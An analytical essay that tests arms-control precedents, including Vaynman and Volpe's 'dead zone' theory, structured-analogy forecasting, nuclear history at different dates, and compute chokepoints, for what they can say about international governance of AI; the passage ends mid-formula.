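Allen and Chan rated dual use as low, moderate or high, and Vermeer marked it yes or no. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that almost every military technology has civilian uses, so the label alone explains little. They replace it with two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different and are developed and deployed differently, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a merchant ship because of its heavy guns and armour, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

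Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe rate the two sectors separately. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. Aircraft score high in both sectors, while nuclear technology scores low in both because it is expensive and has only a few uses, though important ones. Armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little besides triggering controlled avalanches.

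### Detecting cheating without exposing secrets

In an arms control deal, each state has to see enough of the other to catch cheating, but inspectors who see too much may learn things that would help their own government in a war. Vaynman had already studied this trade-off with Andrew Coe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). In her article with Volpe, low distinguishability means inspectors need more access, and high integration makes that access more dangerous to grant.

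An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose access is scored from 0, where a state relies on its own satellites and spies, to 10, where inspectors may go anywhere. A state needs access of 2 to check a distinguishable technology and 6 to check an indistinguishable one. The state under inspection will tolerate 8 if the technology is niche, but only 4 if it is integrated.

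| | Niche (tolerates up to 8) | Integrated (tolerates up to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable (needs 2) | Any access from 2 to 8 works | Access from 2 to 4 works |
| Indistinguishable (needs 6) | Access from 6 to 8 works | Nothing works |

When a technology is both indistinguishable and integrated, inspectors with an access level of 4 can't rule out cheating, and inspectors with a level of 6 learn too many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". A deal is still possible when a technology has only one of these traits, so adding the two scores would not capture their combined effect. Adding the scores for malignity and uncertainty would have the same problem.

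Their main example is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. After the Apollo missions, crewed spaceflight turned to space stations and later the Space Shuttle, which gave civilian craft many reasons to manoeuvre close to other objects in orbit. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused but struggled to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

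The documents show that officials saw the problem, but not that it caused the failure. The United States was developing its own anti-satellite missile and, from 1983, planning missile defences in space. Both gave the administration reasons to refuse even a ban it could have verified.

The history of long-range rockets is better evidence. In 1962 American intelligence analysts reported that Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. When the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964, the Americans insisted on inspections and the Soviets refused. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known centres, and American analysts reported that they could easily tell them apart. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the two sides signed their first agreement to limit these missiles.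 Analysts wrote both reports before anyone knew how the later talks would end, so hindsight can't have influenced them. Satellites had also improved and the two arsenals had become more equal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that such factors made a deal more attractive, but point out that analysts in 1971 attributed the change to the rockets themselves.

### Twenty-nine episodes

The full dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe split the history of five of them in two because the technology changed enough, which makes 29 episodes. They used the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, along with histories of failed negotiations to avoid looking only at successes. The table below adds up their published results.

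| Type of technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Support for the theory, as they judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | 2 | 2 | 2 strong |
| Distinguishable, integrated | 16 | 16 (3 imposed on defeated states) | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 6 | 3 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Indistinguishable, integrated | 5 | 1 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes and evidence against it in none. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because several of the predictions could hardly fail. For indistinguishable but niche technologies, they expect "modest" prospects for arms control. They then count both the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states overcame the difficulty of detection, and the failed missile freeze, where states didn't, as strong support. They also examined why each negotiation went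 as it did, which gives their judgements some weight, but explaining known results is weaker support for a theory than predicting them correctly.

Motor vehicles count as strong support because they are indistinguishable and integrated and no treaty limits them. However, the results list no attempt to negotiate one, and the obvious explanation is that armies need lorries and nobody wanted a ban. Early firearms also had no treaty, yet they are rated "neutral" because other factors had made arms control unattractive.

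An agreement also counts whether or not it worked. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 count, though Japan abandoned their limits within a few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement in the dead zone, also counts, though the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. These data show whether states can reach a deal, whereas Miles and colleagues asked whether a deal changed anything.

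### What the second dimension adds

Predicting that states reached an agreement in all 29 episodes would be right 22 times (76%). Predicting agreement only for distinguishable technologies would be right 25 times (86%). Using integration as well, which means predicting agreement everywhere outside the dead zone, would also be right 25 times, so integration doesn't make this simple forecast more accurate.

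These data also offer little support for the interaction between the two dimensions. Among indistinguishable technologies, states reached agreements on three of the six niche ones and one of the five integrated ones. If four agreements were spread at random across those 11 technologies, at least three would fall in the niche group about 35% of the time.

Integration is more useful for explaining how states check on one another, which is much of what Vaynman and Volpe wanted to explain. States accepted intrusive inspections for nuclear technology, partly because a visitor to a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. For eight distinguishable, integrated technologies, including warships and machine guns, states relied entirely on their own intelligence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did allow highly intrusive inspections, but only for a fixed period.

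Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons identical ratings: indistinguishable, with low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they place chemical weapons with the niche technologies and biological weapons in the dead zone. Both placements match what happened, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspection regime and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't. Vaynman and Volpe justify the placement of chemical weapons by saying that they had a niche role in the armed forces, but they say much the same about biological weapons.

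Of the eleven episodes with mixed ratings for integration, only the chemical one was classed among the niche technologies. Moving it to the dead zone would put one of the most thoroughly inspected treaties in the world in a category where, according to the theory, inspection is nearly impossible. There may be a good reason to treat chemical and biological weapons differently, such as the greater difficulty of detecting microbes, but that reason should be part of the scoring rule and fixed before anyone looks at the treaties.

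This case is worth a second look because there are few others. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen nuclear agreements have included verification. The only major agreements in other fields to include it since the Second World War are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that states have since abandoned.

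### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, since any sign of its purpose would be hidden in the code. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that a state that opened one system to inspectors would expose others.

This forecast goes beyond their data. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, but they left enabling technologies such as electricity out of the dataset. No treaty limits these technologies, so including them would have made the theory look better, but the researchers suspected that states had little to gain from such limits. The exclusion was fair, but if governments do come to want limits on AI, the dataset will offer no comparable case, because it contains no enabling technology that governments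 badly wanted to control.

Distinguishability also depends on what a treaty prohibits. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, forbids every nuclear explosion, so verifying it doesn't require telling weapons tests from peaceful explosions. Inspectors enforcing a limit on all AI training above a certain size wouldn't need to know what each model was for, so the first half of the dead-zone argument, that they can't tell military from civilian use, would no longer apply. Such a limit would sacrifice civilian benefits, and checking it could still expose secrets unless better verification methods prevented that. AI may therefore be in the dead zone for a ban on military models but outside it for a general limit, and a single rating for "AI" can't show this difference.

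Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of which systems they have. Other states can often observe the effects of an action without inspecting any code, though only after the harm is done. Some rules on conduct are no easier to check than limits on systems. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government can confirm that the other keeps humans in control.

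### Longer lists of factors

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth are less pessimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They surveyed successful and unsuccessful attempts to ban or limit weapons, and grouped the factors that seemed to matter under the desirability and feasibility of arms control. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people think it is, and feasibility depends on the political and practical conditions for making restraint work. They think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but states might agree on narrower limits.

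Distinguishability and integration are both aspects of feasibility. Vaynman and Volpe set desirability aside to isolate the effect of technology, which is reasonable when explaining why negotiators got stuck. But leaving desirability out of a forecast is a serious omission, because states don't negotiate limits that none of them wants. Desirability easily explains the motor-vehicle case, for example.

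*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) mentions other conditions. No outside authority can force states to comply, so agreements mostly rely on reciprocity. They are harder to sustain when many actors can obtain the technology, or when one state's cheating tempts others to follow. Clear lines help, a condition that overlaps with distinguishability.

A longer list of factors will nearly always explain past cases better, but it is harder to test. The possible combinations of ratings soon outnumber the cases, as they do with Allen and Chan's five dimensions, and an author can find a factor to explain almost any exception.

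### Predicting conflicts from analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, ran an experiment in which the experts didn't know the outcomes. An administrator gives each expert a short description of a conflict and a list of possible endings. The expert lists as many analogous cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the conflict, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also chooses the listed ending that best matches how each analogy turned out. Under a fixed rule, the forecast is the ending chosen for the analogy the expert rated most similar.

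In the working paper that preceded the article, Green and Armstrong (2004) describe an expert forecasting the outcome of a hostile bid for a telecommunications company. The expert thought of a bank takeover, rated 8, and two mergers, rated 4 and 3. The bank takeover had the highest rating and its outcome matched "succeeded at or near the offered price", so that became the forecast, regardless of how the two mergers ended.

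The experiment used eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, each with three to six possible endings. The researchers recruited experts by email and discarded eight responses from people who recognised a conflict. They compared 97 forecasts from structured analogies with 106 from unaided judgement.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
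| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports pay dispute | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Factory investment | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Retail distribution deal | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Water dispute between states | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. If the method made no difference, each of the eight gaps could just as easily have gone the other way. Only 11 of the 256 possible combinations of directions produce an average gain at least as large as the actual one, which gives the reported p-value of 0.04. The test is one-tailed, and counting equally large losses would double the p-value to about 0.09. Without two of the conflicts, over sports pay and water, the average gain falls from 14 percentage points to 5.

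The researchers didn't assign experts to the methods at random. Structured analogies take more work, so the people who completed the form may have been keener or better informed. There is some evidence against this explanation, since willingness to use the method evidently didn't make people good forecasters. People who had agreed to use it but couldn't think of an analogy made 44 forecasts with 34% accuracy, hardly better than that of unaided experts generally.

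The number of analogies mattered more. Forecasts were 38% accurate when the expert offered one analogy and 56% when they offered two or more. Accuracy reached 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the closest analogy, though only 23 forecasts met both conditions. The study didn't assign experts to find one analogy or several, so those who offered more may simply have known more, and the result doesn't show that an official should always look for a second precedent. General experience doesn't seem to explain the difference, since experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

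### Following the rule

The fixed rule was also more accurate than the forecasts experts made after rating their analogies. The experts were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule. In 22 cases, an expert forecast an outcome that their own analogies didn't support. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Anyone building a precedent matrix therefore has a reason to choose an aggregation rule in advance and stick to it.

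Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that pooled all the analogies, for example by choosing the outcome with the highest total similarity. All four were right only 39% or 40% of the time. So pooling the analogies didn't help, even though having several did, possibly because an expert who thinks of several cases is more likely to think of a very good one, and pooling then mixes it with weaker ones.

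The results mildly support choosing the closest precedent, but not any particular set of columns. Each expert made one overall judgement of similarity, using whatever features seemed relevant to that conflict. A matrix calculates similarity from the same few dimensions for every case, and the experiment didn't test whether that works. The conflicts were also much simpler to score than AI governance, because each had a short list of possible endings and a known result.

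Even a good analogy can mislead if the outcome of the earlier case isn't final. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Critics objected that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The nuclear precedent has a similar problem, since the eight decades without nuclear war after 1945 may reflect good governance or luck.

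### Later tests

Later studies broadly support structured analogies, but few repeat the original design. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and colleagues asked business students to predict how far a disguised space mission had achieved its objectives. The students chose from five ranges, so a random guess would have been right 20% of the time. Unaided students were right 22.64% of the time, and those who first listed and rated analogies were right 27.27% of the time.

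That difference is negligible. The percentages match 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the same number of students got it right each time. The students also made the final forecast themselves, so this wasn't a test of the fixed rule.

When the students discussed their analogies in groups, accuracy rose to 57.14%, which matches four groups out of seven. In the original experiment, collaboration hadn't helped. The groups met last, about a week after the students first saw the problem, so they also had more time to think about it. The result can't settle whether discussion helps, because it comes from a single question and so few groups.

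Litsiou and colleagues also cite a 2018 review by Armstrong and Green, which found that structured analogies reduced forecast errors by an average of 40% across ten comparisons, about double the 21% reduction in the original experiment. The 40% figure is the best summary available, but Armstrong and Green devised the method themselves, and the ten comparisons are not independent replications because they come from only three studies.

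The method also depends on how the administrator describes the problem. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). Someone asked for analogies to an "alarm" will think of other alarms, probably false ones, since those are the ones people remember as alarms. Similarly, asking for analogies to AI as an "arms race" could produce a different list of precedents than asking for analogies to AI as a "new industry", before anyone had rated their similarity.

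### A fair test

A fair test of a precedent matrix needs cases that its author hasn't used. One source would be every proposal that governments submitted to United Nations disarmament bodies over a given period to limit a technology, including those that produced no agreement. Before collecting the outcomes, the author would publish the dimensions, the scoring instructions and the aggregation rule. The instructions would have to cover awkward cases, such as a technology with low military but high civilian integration.

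The raters should work only from documents written before the outcome, with names and dates removed. They would still recognize the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so obscure proposals would make better test cases than famous ones. At least two people should rate each case independently.

The matrix would then have to beat simpler forecasts, including the base rate, the best single dimension and experts' unaided judgement. Suppose a matrix is right 86% of the time and always guessing "agreement" is right 76% of the time, as in the arms control data. A test would need roughly 100 new cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level (one-tailed), which is more than three times as many episodes as Vaynman and Volpe found in several centuries of weapons history.

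For AI, authors could publish probabilities now for specific agreements with deadlines, such as a treaty by 2035 that allows foreign inspectors into data centres. A common measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

Suppose an author who puts AI in the dead zone gives this treaty a 5% chance, and an author who prefers the nuclear precedent gives it 30%. If no treaty appears, they score 0.0025 and 0.09. If one does, they score 0.9025 and 0.49. A treaty would count heavily against the dead-zone forecast. Observers would learn very little from the absence of one, because both authors thought that outcome more likely than not.

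Several dozen forecasts about different agreements would be more informative, though less so than the same number of independent forecasts, because a single change in US-China relations could decide many of them at once. Short deadlines also favour pessimists. Given how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty took, the lack of a comparable AI treaty in 2026 is hardly evidence for the dead zone.

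## Scoring the same precedent at different dates

States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic explosion. In 1946 one country had the bomb and there were no international inspectors. By the time of the treaty, five countries had tested a bomb and inspectors were visiting civilian reactors. An author who gives "nuclear technology" a single row has to choose one date or mix facts from several.

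It is easy to mix dates by accident. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, look for lessons in the years from 1943 to 1951. They also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology, including that outsiders can verify nuclear developments more easily, such as nuclear tests and the deployment of intercontinental missiles. Tests fit the period, since American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test in 1949. But the first American intercontinental missile dates from 1959, according to Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, so the missile example is fair for nuclear technology in general but not for the years they study.

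### Nuclear technology at three dates

The scores below are illustrative and run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for state control means governments lead the technology, and a high score for diffusion means many actors have it.

| Dimension | 1945–46 | 1957–68 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 1 (no inspectors or satellites) | 3 (American satellites photographed Soviet sites from 1960, and the IAEA inspected a few civilian plants) | 4 (more than 180 states have agreed to IAEA inspections) |
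| Physical chokepoint | 3 (the United States and Britain controlled most high-grade uranium ore, but poorer ore was plentiful) | 4 (enriching uranium took enormous plants) | 4 (centrifuge plants are smaller, but exporting states restrict the equipment) |
| State control | 5 (governments ran all the programmes) | 4 (American firms could own reactors from 1954) | 4 (firms run many power stations, and governments own the weapons) |
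| Diffusion | 1 (one state) | 2 (three states had tested a bomb by 1957, and five by 1964) | 2 (nine states have weapons) |

The first and last columns differ by 6 points out of a possible 16, and verifiability accounts for 3 of them. If an author gives AI a 2 for verifiability, that score is one point from nuclear technology's score in 1946 and two points from its score today.

People at the time disagreed about the facts behind some of the 1945–46 scores. Ord reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good ore and couldn't quickly exploit poor ore, so he might have scored the chokepoint at 5. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, warned in September 1944 that the United States couldn't monopolise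 raw materials and that others might catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. Anyone scoring the chokepoint today knows that Bush and Conant were right, so they will find it hard to give Groves's view any weight.

The chokepoint scores 4 at both later dates, but for different reasons. In the 1940s, all the main bomb programmes that tried centrifuges gave up on them. Small teams made them work after the war, and they were about 50 times more efficient than other ways of enriching uranium. This weakened the physical barrier, because more efficient plants could be smaller and easier to hide. Exporting states partly made up for this when they began to coordinate their controls in 1974.

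Verifiability today gets a 4 rather than a 5 because inspectors still depend on consent. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, low verifiability led American officials to propose a form of international control much more intrusive than the present regime.

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other experts had largely written. They assumed that inspection alone wouldn't be enough, so under their plan a United Nations authority would own all the material that could fuel a bomb and would carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a big advantage if the scheme collapsed. National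 power stations would run on "denatured" fuel, which the experts hoped nobody could easily turn into a weapon. Other scientists soon pointed out, correctly, that denaturing was impractical.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the negotiations, presented a revised plan on 14 June. He opened with what Williams (2005) calls "dramatic words" about a choice between the quick and the dead. Baruch wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that American ignorance of Soviet uranium and research was the Soviets' only bargaining power, and that they would lose it before the Americans gave up anything. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviets proposed a ban that would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months. In December, ten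 members of the United Nations commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think this failure had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without appearing to threaten the survival of the Soviet state. Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as niche, which should make inspections easier to tolerate, but that did not help in 1946.

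The later regime was easier to verify because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, and the inspectors mainly check that other states don't divert civilian material. The 4 for verifiability in 2026 applies to that narrower rule. It doesn't mean that anyone could now verify the complete nuclear disarmament that Baruch proposed.

### Scores that governance produced

Critics of an IAEA for AI often point out that inspectors can check nuclear material much more easily than software. If they use the present-day score for ease of inspection, they are comparing a technology that has had decades of inspection with one that has had none. IAEA inspections started more than a decade after the first proposals for control and were weak at first. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they learned its extent only after the 1991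 Gulf War. States then negotiated wider access, including to undeclared sites. Part of today's score is therefore a result of governance, so it can't have been a condition for starting it.

Even in 1946, an inspector with full access would have had plenty to look at, whatever the Soviets were willing to allow. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, the first plants that made them were vast, and the American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. A fairer comparison would therefore score each technology twice, once for what outsiders can check without permission and once for what they could check if states let them in. The second score would show whether a new inspectorate would have something to work with.

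Governments built spy satellites without any treaty requiring them, but American analysts could later use them to check the 1972 limits on missiles. Satellite monitoring was thus a precondition for that agreement, although it didn't exist when Baruch made his proposal. A score can therefore count as a condition or a result, depending on which agreement the author wants to explain.

The low score for diffusion has mixed causes too. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Dozens of states could have built or acquired them, but Vermeer counts ten that ever did, including South Africa, which later gave them up. The treaty partly explains the difference, as do American security guarantees and many governments' lack of interest in a bomb. One governance effort, the American Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, probably sped up the spread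 of weapons by sharing civilian technology, even though much of today's non-proliferation regime grew out of it.

Even the line between peaceful and dangerous uses is partly a product of governance. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes the common claim that nuclear technology has such a line while AI doesn't. She says that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line should go, and that states settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. If she is right, an author can't treat a clear line as a fixed advantage of nuclear technology. But nuclear negotiators could argue about measurable quantities such as enrichment levels, and an AI treaty would need an equivalent.

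### Genetic engineering in 1975 and 2018

Vermeer dates the genetic engineering row of his table to the 1975 Asilomar conference, and warns in the footnote that the technology and the threat have changed since. His text also covers the editing of human embryos in 2018, which would make a very different row:

| Dimension | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Human genome editing, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 3 (a small community of scientists, many of whom knew one another's work) | 2 (regulators learned of the first edited babies after their birth) |
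| Physical chokepoint | 2 (specialised enzymes, which few laboratories made) | 2 (editing tools were cheap, but a pregnancy required a fertility clinic) |
| State control | 3 (public money paid for most of the research, but scientists directed it) | 2 (commercial interests had grown) |
| Diffusion | 2 (a limited number of laboratories) | 4 (laboratories around the world) |

The pause before the Asilomar conference began after scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, because some of them worried that modified microbes might escape and cause cancer. Researchers in universities and industry observed the pause. About 140 people, including journalists, lawyers and five Soviet scientists, attended the conference and agreed that the work should continue with restrictions.

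By 2018 scientists could edit DNA far more precisely with a tool called CRISPR-Cas9. A Chinese scientist broke his government's rules by using it on human embryos and later received a three-year prison sentence. Other researchers had known about his work and hadn't stopped it. Prominent scientists then called for a global moratorium on clinical uses, but others publicly disagreed, and neither the US National Academies nor the World Health Organization strictly recommended one.

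The illustrative scores differ by 4 points, but Vermeer's own four answers would probably be the same at both dates, because he treats neither technology as dual use and finds controllable physical assets in both. Yet he calls the first case a success and the second a failure. He explains that the later debate involved more people, more money and hard ethical disagreements.

The application changed along with the date, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Scientists at Asilomar discussed laboratory safety, whereas the later dispute was about genetic changes that people would pass on to their children. An author who wants advice on laboratory precautions for AI may reasonably choose 1975, but 2018 is more relevant to whether voluntary restraint survives in a large, competitive field.

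### Aviation before and after 1944

Most comparisons of AI with aviation refer to the civil aviation regime that grew out of the Chicago Convention of 1944. Before then, much of the debate about aviation concerned bombing. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that Winston Churchill was among those who wanted to put air power under international control between the wars. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that these efforts may be the next best analogy after the Baruch Plan.

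Military aviation between the wars might get a 2 for verifiability, because Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union despite a ban on having an air force, and unveiled one in 1935. Civil aviation after 1944 might get a 4, because authorities register and certify aircraft, and airlines need permission to land abroad. But much of this increase comes from switching from military to civil aviation. The Chicago Convention doesn't apply to military aircraft, and nobody ever put air power under international control.

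International rules for civil aviation also predate 1944. A 1919 convention required civil aircraft to carry registration marks and certificates of airworthiness, though the United States never ratified it. Aviation looks like a successful precedent partly because people leave out aerial bombing, which frightened governments in the 1930s.

### Which nuclear year is AI in?

Authors often choose a date without giving a rule for it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, compares today's choices about superintelligent AI with those of 1946. Hatz notes that other researchers study 1938 to 1945, when scientists expected a bomb that didn't yet exist, and implicitly compare those scientists to researchers who expect much more powerful AI. Three possible rules would make such choices explicit.

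An author could count the years since each technology's first demonstration:

matching nuclear year = first nuclear demonstration + (2026 − first AI demonstration)

The date chosen for AI depends heavily on what counts as a demonstration. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, AlexNet showed the power of deep learning for image recognition in 2012, and a program called the Logic Theorist proved mathematical theorems in 1956.

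| First AI demonstration | Counting from the discovery of fission (1938) | Counting from the first bomb (1945) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | 1942 | 1949 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 1952 | 1959 |
| Logic Theorist (1956) | 2008 | 2015 |

Matching ChatGPT with the first bomb seems the most natural choice, since each made the public suddenly aware of its technology. This puts the comparison date at 1949, when the American nuclear monopoly ended.

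A second rule picks the date by matching events, but AI's events have come in a different order from those of nuclear technology, so no single year fits them all. AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, which puts it before August 1945. But it has binding rules, including the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and that puts it after August 1946, when President Truman signed the first American law on atomic energy. If "first use" means everyday civilian use, AI is also past 1954, when a nuclear reactor first supplied electricity to a power grid.

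The third rule is to choose the date when the earlier technology had spread about as widely as AI has now. Developers in two countries, the United States and China, build most of the leading AI models. The matching period for nuclear weapons is from 1949, when a second state acquired them, until Britain's first test in October 1952. An author who counts companies instead, and thinks five can build a leading model, would choose 1964, when China became the fifth nuclear power. One who counts ten companies would find no match, because there have never been more than nine nuclear-armed states at once.

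These rules can also change the advice. An author who picks 1944 will study secrecy and the race against Germany. One who picks 1949 will study what to do once a rival has caught up, and one who picks 1959 can study an international agency with inspectors.

Counting years is the weakest rule, because the passage of time doesn't by itself make a treaty easier or harder. Matching diffusion by country suits a treaty, since it shows how many governments have to agree, while matching it by company suits domestic licensing. Matching disasters is more useful for judging what voters and politicians will support. A matrix can use different years for different questions, as long as each has its own row.

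### Are the early years the right ones to study?

Ord makes a good case for studying how the atomic bomb was built. People knew from the start that it would matter, historians have examined it in detail, and five great powers attempted it during the Second World War, so their programmes can be compared. For example, the British and the Germans both wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans never found their mistake and had to rely on scarce heavy water.

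Zaidi and Dafoe are more interested in the early attempts at nuclear governance, because officials had to make policy while very uncertain about the technology and influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly. Röhrlich agrees about the uncertainty and adds that several people involved thought they couldn't prevent the spread of nuclear weapons anyway. Officials facing AI today have more in common with those early officials than with the inspectors who inherited a working system.

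The five bomb programmes give Ord some variety, though they weren't independent, since the Americans and British shared research and the Soviets stole it. There were several proposals for international control, including the Baruch Plan, but only one set of negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this and recommend studying individual decisions instead of relying on the final outcome. That is sensible, but if the failure had as many causes as they think, studying those decisions may teach us more about how officials behave than about what would have made control succeed.

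Hindsight also affects the lessons. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it. Ord says this would have had little downside, because Soviet spies already had access to the secrets. But the two leaders didn't know how much the spies had learned, and Ord accepts that the plan may not have been a good idea on the information available then. He also admits that his list of influential people favours those whose actions were easy to observe and turned out to matter.

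The surviving records are uneven too. Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States because historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so any score for what the Soviets would have accepted is especially uncertain. American documents can also be wrong, because secrecy kept basic facts from the people writing them. In January 1946, military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Anyone scoring 1946 should therefore record both what officials believed and what was true, because even their mistaken beliefs explain their decisions.

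## How AI's own scores on chokepoints and verifiability have changed

In 2017 Allen and Chan wrote that AI development has "few if any physical markers" and rated it hard to monitor. This was a fair description at the time. A month before their study came out, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They had trained the larger of their two versions in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, a run too small for outsiders to notice.

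Leading models now need far more computing power, or compute, than they used to. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes compute the easiest part of AI to govern, for four reasons.

Compute is detectable because the largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres the size of several football fields. One cited Amazon cluster has 20,000 chips and draws more than 25 megawatts. The largest sites have since grown considerably. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts.

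Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off its users, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up each one's speed. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporting states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

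Nvidia already dominated the market for AI chips in 2017, so a chokepoint of sorts existed, but it mattered little while eight chips were enough for important research. The score rose mainly because leading developers came to need many more chips.

Sastry and colleagues also rate the other inputs to AI, and the finished model, in a small matrix of their own:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
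|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

An author who rates "AI" on chokepoints therefore has to choose which column to rate. The compute column is the relevant one for rules about training large models, and the last column for rules about who may use a model. Two of the four ratings in the last column are low.

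The same difference limits the comparison with uranium, in which a chip is like a centrifuge and a data centre like an enrichment plant. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border than uranium. And a state that obtains a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, while someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training.

Excludability is also weaker in practice than in principle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. A leading developer needs many more, but reproducing older capabilities takes fewer chips every year.

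### How fast the chokepoint wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Suppose a capability takes R₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is

R(t) = R₀ / gᵗ

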